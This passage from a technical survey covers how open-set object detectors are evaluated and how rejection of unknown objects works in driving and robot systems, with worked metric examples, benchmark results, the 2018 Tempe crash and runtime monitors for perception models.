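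A threshold that keeps 95% of the 20 boxes on the known-class images rejects one, a correctly labelled car. On the other images, it rejects four of the five boxes (one background box, two camels and a giraffe) and keeps an elephant labelled "cow", so the FPR95 is 20%. The AUROC is 0.91 if the elephant box scores higher than five of the known-class boxes and each of the four rejected boxes scores higher than only the car box. Both figures look good, although the detector missed 80% of the unknown objects.

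Other metrics match boxes to annotated unknown objects, usually with a minimum IoU of 0.5.

| Metric | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute open-set error | number of unknown objects labelled as a known class | 4 before rejection, 1 after |
| Normalised open-set error | the same number divided by all annotated unknown objects | 20% before, 5% after |
| Wilderness impact | open-set errors divided by all other detections labelled as known | 4/21 = 0.19 before, 1/19 = 0.05 after |
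| Unknown recall | share of unknown objects that the system reports as unknown | 3/20 = 15% |
| Unknown precision | share of "unknown" reports that match an unknown object | 3/4 = 75% |
| Unknown average precision | area under the curve of unknown precision against unknown recall | 12.5% |

The two precision figures use only the images with unknown objects. If the rejected car also counted, unknown precision would fall to 3/5, or 60%.

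Average precision depends on how the four rejected boxes are ranked from most to least suspicious. Suppose the order is camel, background, giraffe, camel. Precision is then 1 at the first camel, 2/3 at the giraffe and 3/4 at the second camel. The usual calculation replaces each value with the highest precision at the same or greater recall, which gives 1, 3/4 and 3/4. Each object adds 5% of recall, so the average precision is 5% × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75) = 12.5%. Ranking all three animals above the background box would give the maximum of 15%.

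Absolute open-set error depends on how many unknown objects the test images contain. Faster R-CNN, with the VOC classes as known, made 13,286 open-set errors in *Objects in Semantic Topology* (2021) and 25,472 in Han and colleagues' 60-class test. Montoya and colleagues therefore introduced the normalised version.

Papers usually report wilderness impact at the confidence threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects, but according to *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, their error counts include boxes with confidences as low as 0.05. The 13,286 errors and the wilderness impact of 0.065 in *Objects in Semantic Topology* therefore come from different sets of boxes from the same detector. Changing the threshold can also change which detector scores best on either metric.

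A detector that ignored every unknown object would have a wilderness impact of zero, yet the survey *Open World Object Detection* (2024) treats low wilderness impact as a sign that a detector generalises well to unseen objects. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* prefers a version of the metric that also gives credit for correctly reporting unknown objects, so two papers may use the same name for different quantities.

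Unknown precision has a different weakness, because a correct detection of an unknown object counts as wrong if nobody annotated that object. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) avoids this by building a test from GraspNet-1billion, a completely annotated dataset for robotic grasping. Such datasets are rare, and scenes of objects on a table cover far fewer situations than COCO.

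### Known classes and empty results in the VOS benchmark

Montoya and colleagues re-examined the VOS benchmark in June 2025 and found known classes in pictures that were supposed to contain none. People or parts of people appeared in 106 pictures, dining tables in 142 and other known classes in 4. If a detector correctly labels a person in one of these pictures, the benchmark counts the detection as an error and penalizes a rejection score for keeping it.

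Some of these cases are debatable. "Dining table" is a VOC class, but COCO often annotates only the cutlery and food on a table. Whether a close-up of a pizza shows a dining table depends on how much of the table is visible.

Faster R-CNN also returned no box above its confidence threshold in many of the unknown pictures. The table gives the share of unknown pictures where this happened.

| Detector | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
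|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Faster R-CNN | 35.8% | 27.4% | 45.3% | 59.2% |
| Faster R-CNN trained with VOS | 32.6% | 24.1% | 40.4% | 53.7% |

For the ordinary detector trained on BDD100K, the AUROC on OpenImages therefore covers only about 41% of the pictures. It probably leaves out an even larger share of objects than of pictures, because a picture with one detection can contain other objects that the detector missed. In one example, the detector reported a car in a picture of camels and missed the camels. Rejecting the "car" would improve the AUROC, but the camels would remain undetected.

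### Near, far and farther objects

Montoya and colleagues built a replacement, FindMeIfYouCan. They automatically removed pictures with annotated known classes, then inspected the rest by hand for known-class objects that had not been annotated. For VOC, they divided the remaining pictures by how closely the unknown objects resembled known classes. The near group includes zebras (similar to horses), foxes and bears (dogs), leopards (cats), laptops (televisions) and beds (sofas). The far group contains objects that don't closely resemble any known class. They also added pictures from the COCO and OpenImages training sets to both groups.

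For BDD100K, they only removed pictures with people and called the rest "farther". CLIP's image vectors supported this order, with the farther pictures least similar to the known-class images. In total, the benchmark has 7,767 pictures:

| Known classes | Group | COCO pictures | OpenImages pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | near | 1,174 | 908 |
| VOC | far | 938 | 1,179 |
| BDD100K | farther | 1,873 | 1,695 |

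Montoya and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with and without VOS, the one-stage detector YOLOv8 and the transformer detector RT-DETR. They combined these detectors with scores based on the outputs (such as softmax confidence and energy), the features just before the logits (such as Mahalanobis distance), both together, or earlier layers. Many of the scores couldn't be used with YOLOv8 because it has no final layer of features tied to single boxes. Every threshold kept 95% of the detections of known objects.

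On average, the systems identified about 14% of the near unknown objects. They identified about 3% of the farther ones with output-based and mixed scores, and about 9% with features or earlier layers. The table shows how ordinary Faster R-CNN with the energy score handled the other objects. Its last column is what remains after subtracting the previous two.

| Test set | AUROC | Identified as unknown | Accepted as known | Ignored, approximately |
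|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO near | 0.865 | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59% |
| OpenImages near | 0.815 | 15.2% | 18.1% | 67% |
| COCO far | 0.823 | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80% |
| OpenImages far | 0.818 | 6.6% | 5.8% | 88% |
| COCO farther | 0.724 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95% |
| OpenImages farther | 0.733 | 3.4% | 0.6% | 96% |

AUROC is almost the same for the near and far OpenImages pictures, but the system identified more than twice as many of the near objects. A Faster R-CNN is more likely to return a box for a near object, such as a zebra, than for an object unlike anything in its training data. It is also more likely to give that box a known label that is not rejected. In image classification, similarity to the known classes only makes unknown objects harder to reject, but in detection it also makes them easier to find.

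A rejection score can move an object only between the "identified" and "accepted" columns. On the farther COCO pictures, these two columns add up to 5%, so even a perfect score could have identified only about one unknown object in twenty. On the farther OpenImages pictures, a score based on an earlier layer, which Montoya and colleagues call LaRD, came close to perfect, with an AUROC of 0.977 and an FPR95 of 8.6%, but it identified only 3.4% of the unknown objects.

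The low figures for farther objects are therefore due more to the detector and its confidence threshold than to the rejection scores. Montoya and colleagues suggest lowering that threshold, because the rejection score will filter out the extra boxes. A lower threshold would let through more unknown objects for the score to reject, but also more background boxes and wrong labels.

The farther group differs from the others in its detectors as well as in similarity. Its detectors were trained on road scenes and have a lower mAP on their own known classes (31.2 for Faster R-CNN, against 48.7 on VOC). The drop from far to farther may come partly from this change of detector. The comparison between near and far is cleaner because both use the same detector.

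AUROC still has some value. Across all methods and test sets, AUROC and FPR95 correlated with unknown recall, unknown average precision and normalised open-set error, with absolute values of 0.56 to 0.70. Neither correlated with unknown precision, so a better AUROC did not indicate whether the rejected boxes matched annotated unknown objects.

### Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian density

Two scores in the benchmark's detailed results, Mahalanobis distance and the mixture density from deep deterministic uncertainty, are closely related to GMM-Det's. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the unknown recall.

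| Test set | Faster R-CNN, Mahalanobis | Faster R-CNN, density | RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | RT-DETR, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO near | 0.598 / 0.2% | 0.640 / 0.5% | 0.966 / 22.8% | 0.964 / 22.5% |
| OpenImages near | 0.597 / 0.2% | 0.704 / 0.6% | 0.917 / 24.8% | 0.912 / 23.5% |
| COCO far | 0.649 / 0.1% | 0.683 / 0.4% | 0.872 / 6.6% | 0.867 / 6.4% |
| OpenImages far | 0.603 / 0.0% | 0.663 / 0.1% | 0.920 / 12.6% | 0.914 / 11.7% |
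| COCO farther | 0.895 / 3.1% | 0.908 / 2.0% | 0.991 / 25.0% | 0.991 / 24.7% |
| OpenImages farther | 0.890 / 1.8% | 0.915 / 1.0% | 0.997 / 14.9% | 0.996 / 14.9% |

On Faster R-CNN trained on VOC, both scores were nearly useless, because a threshold that kept 95% of the known detections also kept almost all the unknown ones. Mahalanobis distance had the same weakness on this layer in the PLUM experiments.

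On RT-DETR, both scores were among the best. In the near COCO pictures, the density score caught nearly all the unknown objects for which RT-DETR returned a box, but the system still missed about three quarters of all the unknown objects. Most of the advantage of feature-based scores on farther objects also comes from RT-DETR. With ordinary Faster R-CNN, those scores identified 1.0% to 3.3% of the farther objects, about the same as the output-based scores (1.7% to 3.4%).

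RT-DETR had an advantage over the other detectors because Montoya and colleagues started from a version already trained on COCO's 80 classes. That training included labelled zebras, bears and laptops, so these objects were not new to the network even though it no longer had labels for them. The near OpenImages pictures are better evidence because they include foxes, leopards and other animals outside COCO's classes, and the scores reached an AUROC above 0.91 there too. But we can't tell how much of this success comes from RT-DETR's design and how much from pretraining.

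These results don't show how well GMM-Det would do. GMM-Det fits several Gaussians per class to the logits of a detector trained with the anchor loss, while this test fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of ordinary detectors. Those detectors were also trained without the constraints that deep deterministic uncertainty uses.

### Should a detector find every unknown object?

Miller et al. and Dhamija et al. want a detector to find known objects without labelling unknown ones as known, so ignoring an unknown object such as a camel is correct. Du et al. want the system to flag unknown objects, but only those the detector has already returned a box for. Methods such as NAN-SPOT are designed to find all the unknown objects in an image.

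*OSR-ViT* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2024) defends the more ambitious goal, arguing that a detector could be perfect by the older standards and still be dangerous, because a car needs to detect an unfamiliar obstacle and a medical system needs to detect an abnormality it has never seen. The paper also objects to keeping known and unknown objects in separate images. In its tests, an image can contain both, and each box is classed as known, unknown or background using the annotations.

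Their summary metric, average open-set precision, uses 21 targets for unknown recall, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. For each target, evaluators find the rejection threshold that reaches it and measure mAP on the known classes. The metric is the mean of the 21 values, with zero for any target the detector can't reach. A detector that finds at most half of the unknown objects can reach only 11 targets, so even with a constant mAP of 70 at those targets it would score 11 × 70 / 21 ≈ 37. The metric thus penalises ignored objects, which AUROC leaves out.

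Avoiding open-set errors and finding unknown objects can favour different detectors. Ammar and colleagues tested several detectors on a combined VOC and COCO test set. OpenDet, by Han and colleagues, made the fewest open-set errors (3,712) but had an unknown recall of only 14.5%. Ammar and colleagues' own detector, OW-DETR++, had an unknown recall of 36.0% but made 13,470 errors. OpenDet is better for a system that must not act on wrong labels, and OW-DETR++ is better for one that must detect as many objects as possible.

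### The problem of defining an object

Hosoya and colleagues argue in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* that "find every unknown object" is not a well-defined task. An image classifier only has to decide whether an image's class is known, but a detector must also decide which parts of the image to box. Annotations teach it this for known classes but not for unknown objects, so it is unclear whether a car's tyres, for example, should be boxed.

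This makes both training and evaluation difficult. If a detector labels a tyre as an unknown object, that may be a useful discovery or a false positive, depending on whether a tyre counts as an object, which nobody has decided. Absolute open-set error and wilderness impact avoid the problem because they count only unknown objects mislabelled as known, but for the same reason they can't measure how well a detector finds unknown objects.

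Hosoya and colleagues propose limiting the task to unknown classes within a named super-class, such as animals or traffic signs. An app that recognises some animal species would have to report other animals as unknown but could ignore other objects, such as tyres. A driver-assistance system trained on the signs of one region would have to report unfamiliar signs in another. Evaluators can then annotate every object in the super-class and calculate average precision for unknown objects as they do for known ones.

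They tested this with animals and vehicles from OpenImages, 200 species of birds, and 400 kinds of traffic sign. Their baseline, which needed no special training, divides a box's highest class confidence by its second highest and reports the object as unknown if the ratio is too low. With a threshold of 15, a box with confidences of 0.60 for dog and 0.03 for cat has a ratio of 20, so it is labeled as a dog. If the confidence for cat were 0.20, the ratio would be 3 and the object would be reported as unknown. The table shows unknown average precision, averaged over minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95. ORE is Joseph's energy-based detector, and FCOS is an ordinary one-stage detector.

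| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Birds | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 15.6 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 0.4 |
| VOS | 6.1 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| OpenDet | 33.0 | 14.4 | 27.0 | 9.9 |
| Faster R-CNN with the ratio | 34.2 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 3.0 |
| FCOS with the ratio | 41.8 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 4.4 |

The baselines did best on animals and vehicles, and OpenDet did best on birds and traffic signs. VOS did poorly on all of them, although it clearly beats softmax confidence on its own benchmark. This may be partly because VOS has no score for ranking unknown objects, so Hosoya and colleagues had to rank them by its energy. A weakness of the baselines is that their thresholds differed between datasets, and a developer would have to choose them without seeing unknown objects. No method came close to practical accuracy on traffic signs.

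### A unified benchmark for road scenes

Ammar and colleagues extend the idea to several super-classes at once, because a car encounters vehicles, animals and signs in the same scene. Their benchmark, OpenImagesRoad, has 228,153 pictures with at least one vehicle or street sign and no indoor objects. A class is known if it is in the more frequent half of its super-class and has at least 60 examples. Otherwise it is unknown. This gives 50 known and 113 unknown classes. They removed classes that describe parts of objects, such as clothing. Any detection outside the chosen super-classes counts as false.

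Ammar and colleagues' benchmark keeps images with unknown objects out of the training set and uses them only for validation and testing. Miller and colleagues had already removed held-out classes from the training images for GMM-Det, though Ammar and colleagues believed their benchmark was the first of its kind.

They also add two metrics that separate finding an object from naming it. Class-agnostic average precision measures only whether the boxes match objects, regardless of label. Super-class average precision also counts a label as correct if it is either "unknown" or a known class from the right super-class. Labelling an unknown helicopter as an airplane would count as correct, and that label may be good enough for some uses. The next table gives results on pictures that contain only unknown objects.

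| Metric | OpenDet | OW-DETR++ |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown recall | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Unknown average precision | 45.4 | 9.0 |
| Class-agnostic average precision | 32.5 | 56.4 |
| Super-class average precision | 11.7 | 37.9 |

OW-DETR++ and OpenDet have almost the same unknown recall but very different average precision. OW-DETR++ learns to find unknown objects by training on regions that a separate vision network marks as likely objects. It places boxes well but often gives them a related known label. OpenDet is better at reporting objects as unknown, but it often returns two boxes for one object, one labelled unknown and the other known. The extra box counts as a false positive in the class-agnostic metric.

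When the test also included known objects, unknown average precision fell from 45.4 to 9.3 for OpenDet and from 9.0 to 3.1 for OW-DETR++, probably because known cars and signs reported as unknown now counted as false positives. Tests that use only pictures of unknown objects, including FindMeIfYouCan's measures of unknown precision, leave out these false positives.

Naming the super-classes makes the score meaningful but limits what the benchmark can test. Furniture is not among the super-classes of OpenImagesRoad, so a detector would get no credit for reporting a sofa on the road. A developer can add furniture to the list, but the benchmark still can't measure how a detector handles objects that nobody thought to include.

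## What rejection does in a driving or robot system

A rejection score only marks a detection as suspect. Another part of the system, such as the planner that chooses a car's speed and path, must then act on it. Miller and colleagues leave this response to the application. A system can delete the detection, relabel its box as "unknown obstacle", or slow down and ask a person for help.

### Deleting, relabelling or asking

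Suppose a car's detector labels a sheep on the road as a cow. The box is still in the right place, so a planner that brakes for cows will also brake for the sheep. If the system deletes the detection, the planner receives the same input as for an empty road. Deletion removes the open-set error but turns the sheep into an ignored object, the other failure that Montoya and colleagues describe. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that later parts of the system then have nothing to act on and no sign that anything is missing.

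Relabelling the sheep as unknown keeps its position and drops only its predicted class. The planner uses the class to anticipate how an object will move, so it needs a separate rule for unknown obstacles, such as tracking them, leaving extra room and assuming that they may move in any direction.

Acting on a wrong label is worse than deleting the detection when the action depends mainly on the class. A robot asked to fetch a drink might pick up a sprayer of cleaning fluid that its detector has labelled as a bottle. If it deletes the detection, it leaves the sprayer alone and keeps looking. A car that reads an unfamiliar sign as a speed limit of 80 may accelerate, but if it discards the reading, it keeps to the previous limit. The robot still shouldn't delete the detection entirely, because its arm could knock the sprayer over. The part of the system that chooses what to grasp should ignore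 the detection, while the part that plans the arm's path should treat it as an obstacle.

A system can ask for help when it is safe to wait. Miller and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect the unknown objects around it, ask its user to label them and continue training. A kitchen robot can stop until it gets an answer, but a car on a motorway can't, and sudden braking is also dangerous. How often the system would stop or ask depends mostly on how many known objects it wrongly rejects.

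### How many rejections are correct

With Faster R-CNN on the VOC split, GMM-Det kept 70.2% of correct detections at an OSR of 5%. If 100 of 10,000 detections were unknown objects and the other 9,900 were correctly labelled known ones, then at those rates GMM-Det would reject 95 of the unknown objects and about 2,950 (29.8%) of the known ones. False alarms would make up 97% of the roughly 3,045 rejections.

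The table repeats the calculation for softmax entropy and for an OSR of 20%, using Miller and colleagues' results for the same detector.

| Score and OSR | TPR | Unknown objects rejected | Known objects rejected | False alarms among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM-Det, 5% | 70.2% | 95 | 2,950 | 96.9% |
| Softmax entropy, 5% | 48.7% | 95 | 5,079 | 98.2% |
| GMM-Det, 20% | 89.0% | 80 | 1,089 | 93.2% |
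| Softmax entropy, 20% | 76.7% | 80 | 2,307 | 96.6% |

At an OSR of 5%, GMM-Det causes over 2,100 fewer false alarms than entropy, but the share of rejections that are false alarms barely changes. Known objects outnumber unknown ones by 99 to 1, so rejecting even a small percentage of known objects produces more false alarms than correct rejections. For half of the rejections to be correct, the score would have to keep 99% of known objects while rejecting 95% of unknown ones.

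Rejection makes the accepted detections more reliable. Before rejection, 1 in 100 is an unknown object. Afterwards, GMM-Det leaves 5 among about 6,955, or 1 in 1,400. This is useful to a robot that can skip many objects and grasp only those detected with low uncertainty, but much less useful to a car, which has to account for every object in its path.

At an OSR of 5%, GMM-Det wrongly rejects 31 known objects for every unknown one it catches, so rejection is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong label does more than 31 times as much harm as rejecting a correct detection. For entropy, the ratio is 53. Deleting the detection of a pedestrian can kill someone, so deletion is unlikely to be worthwhile in a car. Relabelling the pedestrian as an unknown obstacle does far less harm if the planner handles unknown obstacles cautiously.

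The 1% share of unknown objects in this calculation is invented. With a share of 10%, false alarms would fall to 74% of GMM-Det's rejections, and with 0.1% they would rise to 99.7%. The TPR and OSR were measured on everyday photographs with an ideal threshold, and could differ on road scenes. The calculation also leaves out closed-set errors, such as a horse labelled as a cow, which would be useful to reject. It counts detections rather than objects, so a camera that records 25 frames per second with ten known objects in each would produce about 75 false alarms per second, many of them on the same few objects.

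### Evidence from several frames and sensors

A car's camera captures most objects in many frames, so the system can wait for repeated evidence before it responds. Suppose the 10,000 detections are instead 10,000 objects, each visible in five frames, and the system flags an object only if the score rejects it in every frame. If the frames were independent, the system would flag 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the unknown objects and 0.298⁵, or 0.2%, of the known ones. It would make 77 correct flags and 23 false alarms, compared with 95 and 2,950 with one frame.

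Frames of the same object are far from independent, however. A snow-covered car looks unusual in all five frames. Suppose the score always rejects 10% of known objects and rejects the rest independently in 22% of frames. The rate per frame is still 29.8%, but the system now flags about 995 known objects, and 93% of its flags are false alarms. Waiting for more frames reduces random errors in the score but not consistent ones. It also leaves the car less time to brake.

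Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, measured how much pooling classifications across video frames improves traffic-sign recognition. Their system, Edge-TSR, finds signs with a YOLOv8 detector, follows each sign through the video and classifies it with a separate network trained on 41 kinds of Indian sign. It analyses every third frame and keeps the last five classifications of each sign. When one label has enough votes and a high enough average confidence, the system locks that label. Pooling raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33% and added only 0.07 milliseconds per analysed frame.

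The lock can make open-set errors persist, because once Edge-TSR has locked a known label, it ignores later "unknown" results. Only another known label can replace the locked one, and its average confidence must be higher by a set margin. If the system classifies an unfamiliar sign as "speed limit 80" often and confidently enough to lock that label, later "unknown" results won't change the output. A known label can replace a locked "unknown" on weaker evidence. A system meant to reject unknown objects would have to let "unknown" results overturn a known label. Mishra and colleagues also measure how steadily the system labels each sign, and they warn that a system that always returns the same wrong label would score 100% on this measure.

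Their tests also show how a rejection rule can fail on another detector. Edge-TSR relabels small boxes as unknown if the classifier calls them advertisements. When Mishra and colleagues added this rule, the tracker and the pooling to the YOLO-TS detector, the rule relabelled 13.4% of the detector's boxes and the tracker dropped another 7.4%. Average precision per class rose from 58.6% to 67.5%, but average recall fell from 66.9% to 58.0%, and mAP at a minimum IoU of 0.5 fell from 70.5 to 55.8.

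A second sensor, such as lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or radar (which uses radio waves), can supply evidence that more camera frames don't. If a camera score and a lidar score each had GMM-Det's rates and made independent mistakes, rejecting only the objects that both flag would catch 90 of the 100 unknown objects and cause 879 false alarms. Rejecting every object that either one flags would catch nearly all 100 but also reject about half of the known objects. Snow or an odd shape can make both scores wrong at once, so requiring agreement would probably help less in practice.

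Combining scores in this way may not be the best use of lidar. Lidar can detect a solid object 40 metres ahead without classifying it. A planner can brake for that object even if the camera's detector has missed or mislabelled it, and use the camera's label only where it would change the action.

### The Tempe crash

A planner can fail even when the sensors have detected the obstacle. In March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its label for her changed repeatedly between vehicle, "other" and bicycle.

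Each time the system reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It treated an object newly labelled "other" as stationary. The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management.

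Strictly speaking, calling a pedestrian a vehicle or a bicycle was a closed-set error, not an open-set one, because all three were known classes. A person pushing a bicycle was an unusual example of a known class. The fallback label "other" was not an open-set error either, because it did not assign the object to a known class.

The case is still relevant to how a system should respond to a flagged detection. A perfect rejection score would have replaced the wrong labels with something like "other", which the system was already using part of the time. That label did not help, because the planner assumed that objects labelled "other" were stationary. A safer design would have kept her tracking history whenever her label changed and predicted her movement from her measured positions.

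### Training a detector to report unknown objects

Relabelling a detection as an unknown obstacle is possible only if the detector has returned a box. Ilyas and colleagues try to remove this limit by adding "unknown" to the detector's classes and training it on artificial examples in street scenes. Their method, SynOE-OD, prepares the examples in three steps:

1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, which gave 90 classes.
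2. Use the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint such objects into road photographs, either on free road or in place of a known object.
3. Check each result with the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO, which tightens the box around a successful painting and exposes failed ones.

The check matters because the generator sometimes draws a new car when prompted for a penguin, and training on that image would teach the detector to treat cars as unknown objects. Ilyas and colleagues found 1,307 such cars, and restoring the originals raised average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. The final training set had 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 artificial unknown ones.

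VOS uses its artificial outliers only to train the detector to classify boxes, so it doesn't teach the detector to find more objects. Ilyas and colleagues trained both methods on the same street images and tested them on three sets of real images. RoadObstacle and LostAndFound show obstacles from a car's viewpoint, while RoadAnomaly contains pictures from the web.

| Method and test set | Unknown objects found | Unknown objects missed | False positives | Recall |
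|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS, RoadObstacle | 16 | 541 | 17 | 2.9% |
| SynOE-OD, RoadObstacle | 474 | 83 | 471 | 85.2% |
| VOS, RoadAnomaly | 291 | 440 | 2,359 | 39.8% |
| SynOE-OD, RoadAnomaly | 419 | 312 | 1,222 | 57.3% |
| VOS, LostAndFound | 334 | 1,594 | 921 | 17.3% |
| SynOE-OD, LostAndFound | 1,245 | 683 | 2,565 | 64.6% |

SynOE-OD found far more of the unknown objects, which supports training the detector to locate them rather than only scoring its existing boxes. But half of its "unknown" boxes on RoadObstacle were false positives, as were two thirds on LostAndFound and three quarters on RoadAnomaly. A planner that braked hard for every such box would often brake without reason, so the system would still need tracking or another sensor.

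The extra class slightly lowered mAP on known objects, from 40.8 to 38.8. The drop was largest for bicycles (3.5 points) and trailers (3.2 points). Both are rare in the training images, and the generator had painted over some of them. Using only a quarter of the artificial objects kept most of the benefit and lowered mAP by 0.4 points in a similar test.

ChatGPT's list included 20 classes that also appear in the test sets, so the detector could have been recognising objects it had seen in training. Ilyas and colleagues removed those classes and retrained. Average precision fell by at most 1.5 points for a detector related to DETR and by up to 3.6 points on LostAndFound for Grounding DINO. Removing 20 classes that were not in the test sets caused a similar fall for Grounding DINO, which suggests that the variety of classes matters more than whether they match the test objects.

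### Scores for lidar detectors

Lidar detectors also give known labels to unknown objects. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) adds a rejection score to a lidar detector without changing the detector. A small network takes the detector's features at the centre of a box, the box's size and position, and a summary of the scene. From these inputs, it learns to produce the vector that CLIP gives to a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian." At test time, an object's score is the highest similarity between its vector and any known class's sentence vector, multiplied by the length of the object's vector. Training requires no unknown objects.

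Kösel and colleagues tested it on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, treating nine rare classes as unknown. They used two versions of the detector CenterPoint. One divides the lidar points into small cubes (voxels), and the other divides them into vertical columns (pillars). Each cell below gives the AUROC and then the average precision for unknown objects.

| Score | Voxel version | Pillar version |
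|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.822 / 5.3% | 0.788 / 5.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.889 / 13.7% | 0.904 / 19.3% |
| Rescaled known objects as outliers | 0.890 / 24.7% | 0.842 / 10.2% |
| ALOOD | 0.902 / 21.5% | 0.912 / 24.7% |

Average precision was only 21.5% despite an AUROC of 0.90, so nearly four in five flagged detections were known objects, averaged over recall levels. These measurements show the base-rate effect, in which precision falls as known objects become more common but AUROC doesn't change. AUROC can also understate differences between methods. On the voxel version, ALOOD's AUROC was only 0.013 above that of softmax confidence, but its average precision was more than 50% higher.

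ALOOD can't flag an obstacle if CenterPoint returns no box for it. Scoring every lidar point avoids this limit. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a score that corrects for some known classes being much more common than others. It reports an average precision of 61.31% on the STU test set, more than ten times the previous best result. That figure is calculated over points, so a large obstacle close to the car contributes far more than a small, distant one. It can't be compared with ALOOD's figures, which are calculated over objects.

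### Speed and false alarms on embedded hardware

A car or robot has to run detection and rejection on a small onboard computer. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing method, PixOOD, to the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer built for cars and robots. PixOOD scores small patches covering the whole image, so it can flag an obstacle that an object detector would miss.

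PixOOD's score resembles those of GMM-Det and PLUM. For each patch and each known class, it computes a class logit and the distance to the nearest of 1,000 typical patches of that class. A Gaussian describes how these two numbers vary for known patches. PixOOD takes the ratio of the Gaussian's density to a reference density for unknown patches, then ranks that ratio among those of known patches. If the rank is low for every class, PixOOD flags the patch.

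The original program spent most of its time moving data to the main processor and scoring one class after another. De Martino and colleagues computed the scores in advance on a grid of 200 by 200 points per class and moved the look-up to the graphics processor. With other optimisations, this raised the speed from 4.2 to 75 frames per second, well above their target of 25. The graphics processor used 0.44 joules per frame. Density scoring itself is therefore unlikely to prevent real-time use.

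The accuracy results are less encouraging. On LostAndFound, average precision was 87.46% when de Martino and colleagues evaluated only the road and pavement, as the standard test does, and 0.20% when they evaluated the whole frame. Part of the drop comes from the base rate, since small obstacles take up a tiny share of a full image. But the false positive rate, which doesn't depend on the base rate, also rose. At a threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels, PixOOD flagged 1.81% of the other pixels on the road and pavement, and 70.49% of those in the whole frame.

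A car could ignore anything flagged outside the road, which would remove most of these false alarms. It would then depend on a correct estimate of where the road is, and it could miss an animal about to step onto the road.

PixOOD's best speed and best accuracy also come from different settings. It reached 75 frames per second on images 640 pixels wide, but its 87.46% result came from images 2,048 pixels wide. On railway scenes with artificially inserted obstacles, average precision rose from 39.5% at 640 pixels to 46.8% at 896 pixels, where the speed was 35.5 frames per second, still above the target.

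Mishra and colleagues tested Edge-TSR on the smaller Jetson Orin Nano. During a 55-minute drive over 26 kilometres, it ran at 16 frames per second without overheating. Each sign in view added about 20 milliseconds of classification time, so the system slowed down in busy streets, where a driver most needs it. They also found that three earlier sign detectors scored 20 to 30 points lower in mAP on videos than on photographs selected from those videos. The selection left out frames with heavy glare or motion blur, so rejection scores tested only on selected photographs may also look better than they are.

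### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a model's outputs while the model is running. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches. Recognising unfamiliar inputs is only a substitute for this goal, because a monitor that does so can reject correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs and accept errors on familiar ones.

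They illustrate the first case by brightening images for an image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% after moderate brightening. If a monitor rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar, about four out of five of the rejected predictions would have been correct. This can't happen with an image of an unknown class, because every known label is wrong for it.

To measure the second case, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They tested it on combinations of three sets of known images, two network designs and nine kinds of unfamiliar input, including new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. Even in the 18 tests with new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and all the errors it missed were mistakes on known classes.

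The size of that gap depends on how many unfamiliar images a test contains, and such tests usually contain many. Suppose the object detector mislabels 500 of the 9,900 known objects in the earlier example. A perfect method for spotting unknown objects would catch 100 of the 600 wrong labels, or 17%. Where unknown objects are rare, most of a detector's errors may therefore be closed-set errors, which the OSR and AUROC in Miller and colleagues' tests leave out.

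Counting those errors would also make rejection look more useful. If GMM-Det rejected, say, 400 of the 500 mislabelled known objects, 15% of its rejections would be correct instead of 3%. It might well reject that many, because misclassified objects often have logits between the class centres.

Guérin and colleagues also found that six monitors ranked differently depending on whether the goal was to catch errors or unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box, which accepts only features within the range seen in training, was clearly the most cautious when judged on errors, but not on unfamiliar inputs. Fitting it only to training images that the classifier had labelled correctly raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. GMM-Det likewise collects logits only from correct detections.

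The argument is persuasive for a system that acts on class labels, but for object detection it must also account for ignored objects and for how much each error matters. The tests used image classifiers, so they did not include ignored objects, which a monitor of a detector's boxes can't catch. Calling a van a car may not change what the planner does, while calling a pedestrian a traffic cone may be fatal. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to landing aircraft by camera, describes the inputs a monitor should accept as those on which the model is "acceptably accurate". For a car, acceptable accuracy would have to depend on what the car does in response.

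This approach still requires separate tests with unknown objects. A monitor can score well overall by catching the common confusions between known classes while missing every error caused by an unknown object, such as a sheep. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images when testing how well monitors catch errors.

### What safety standards ask for

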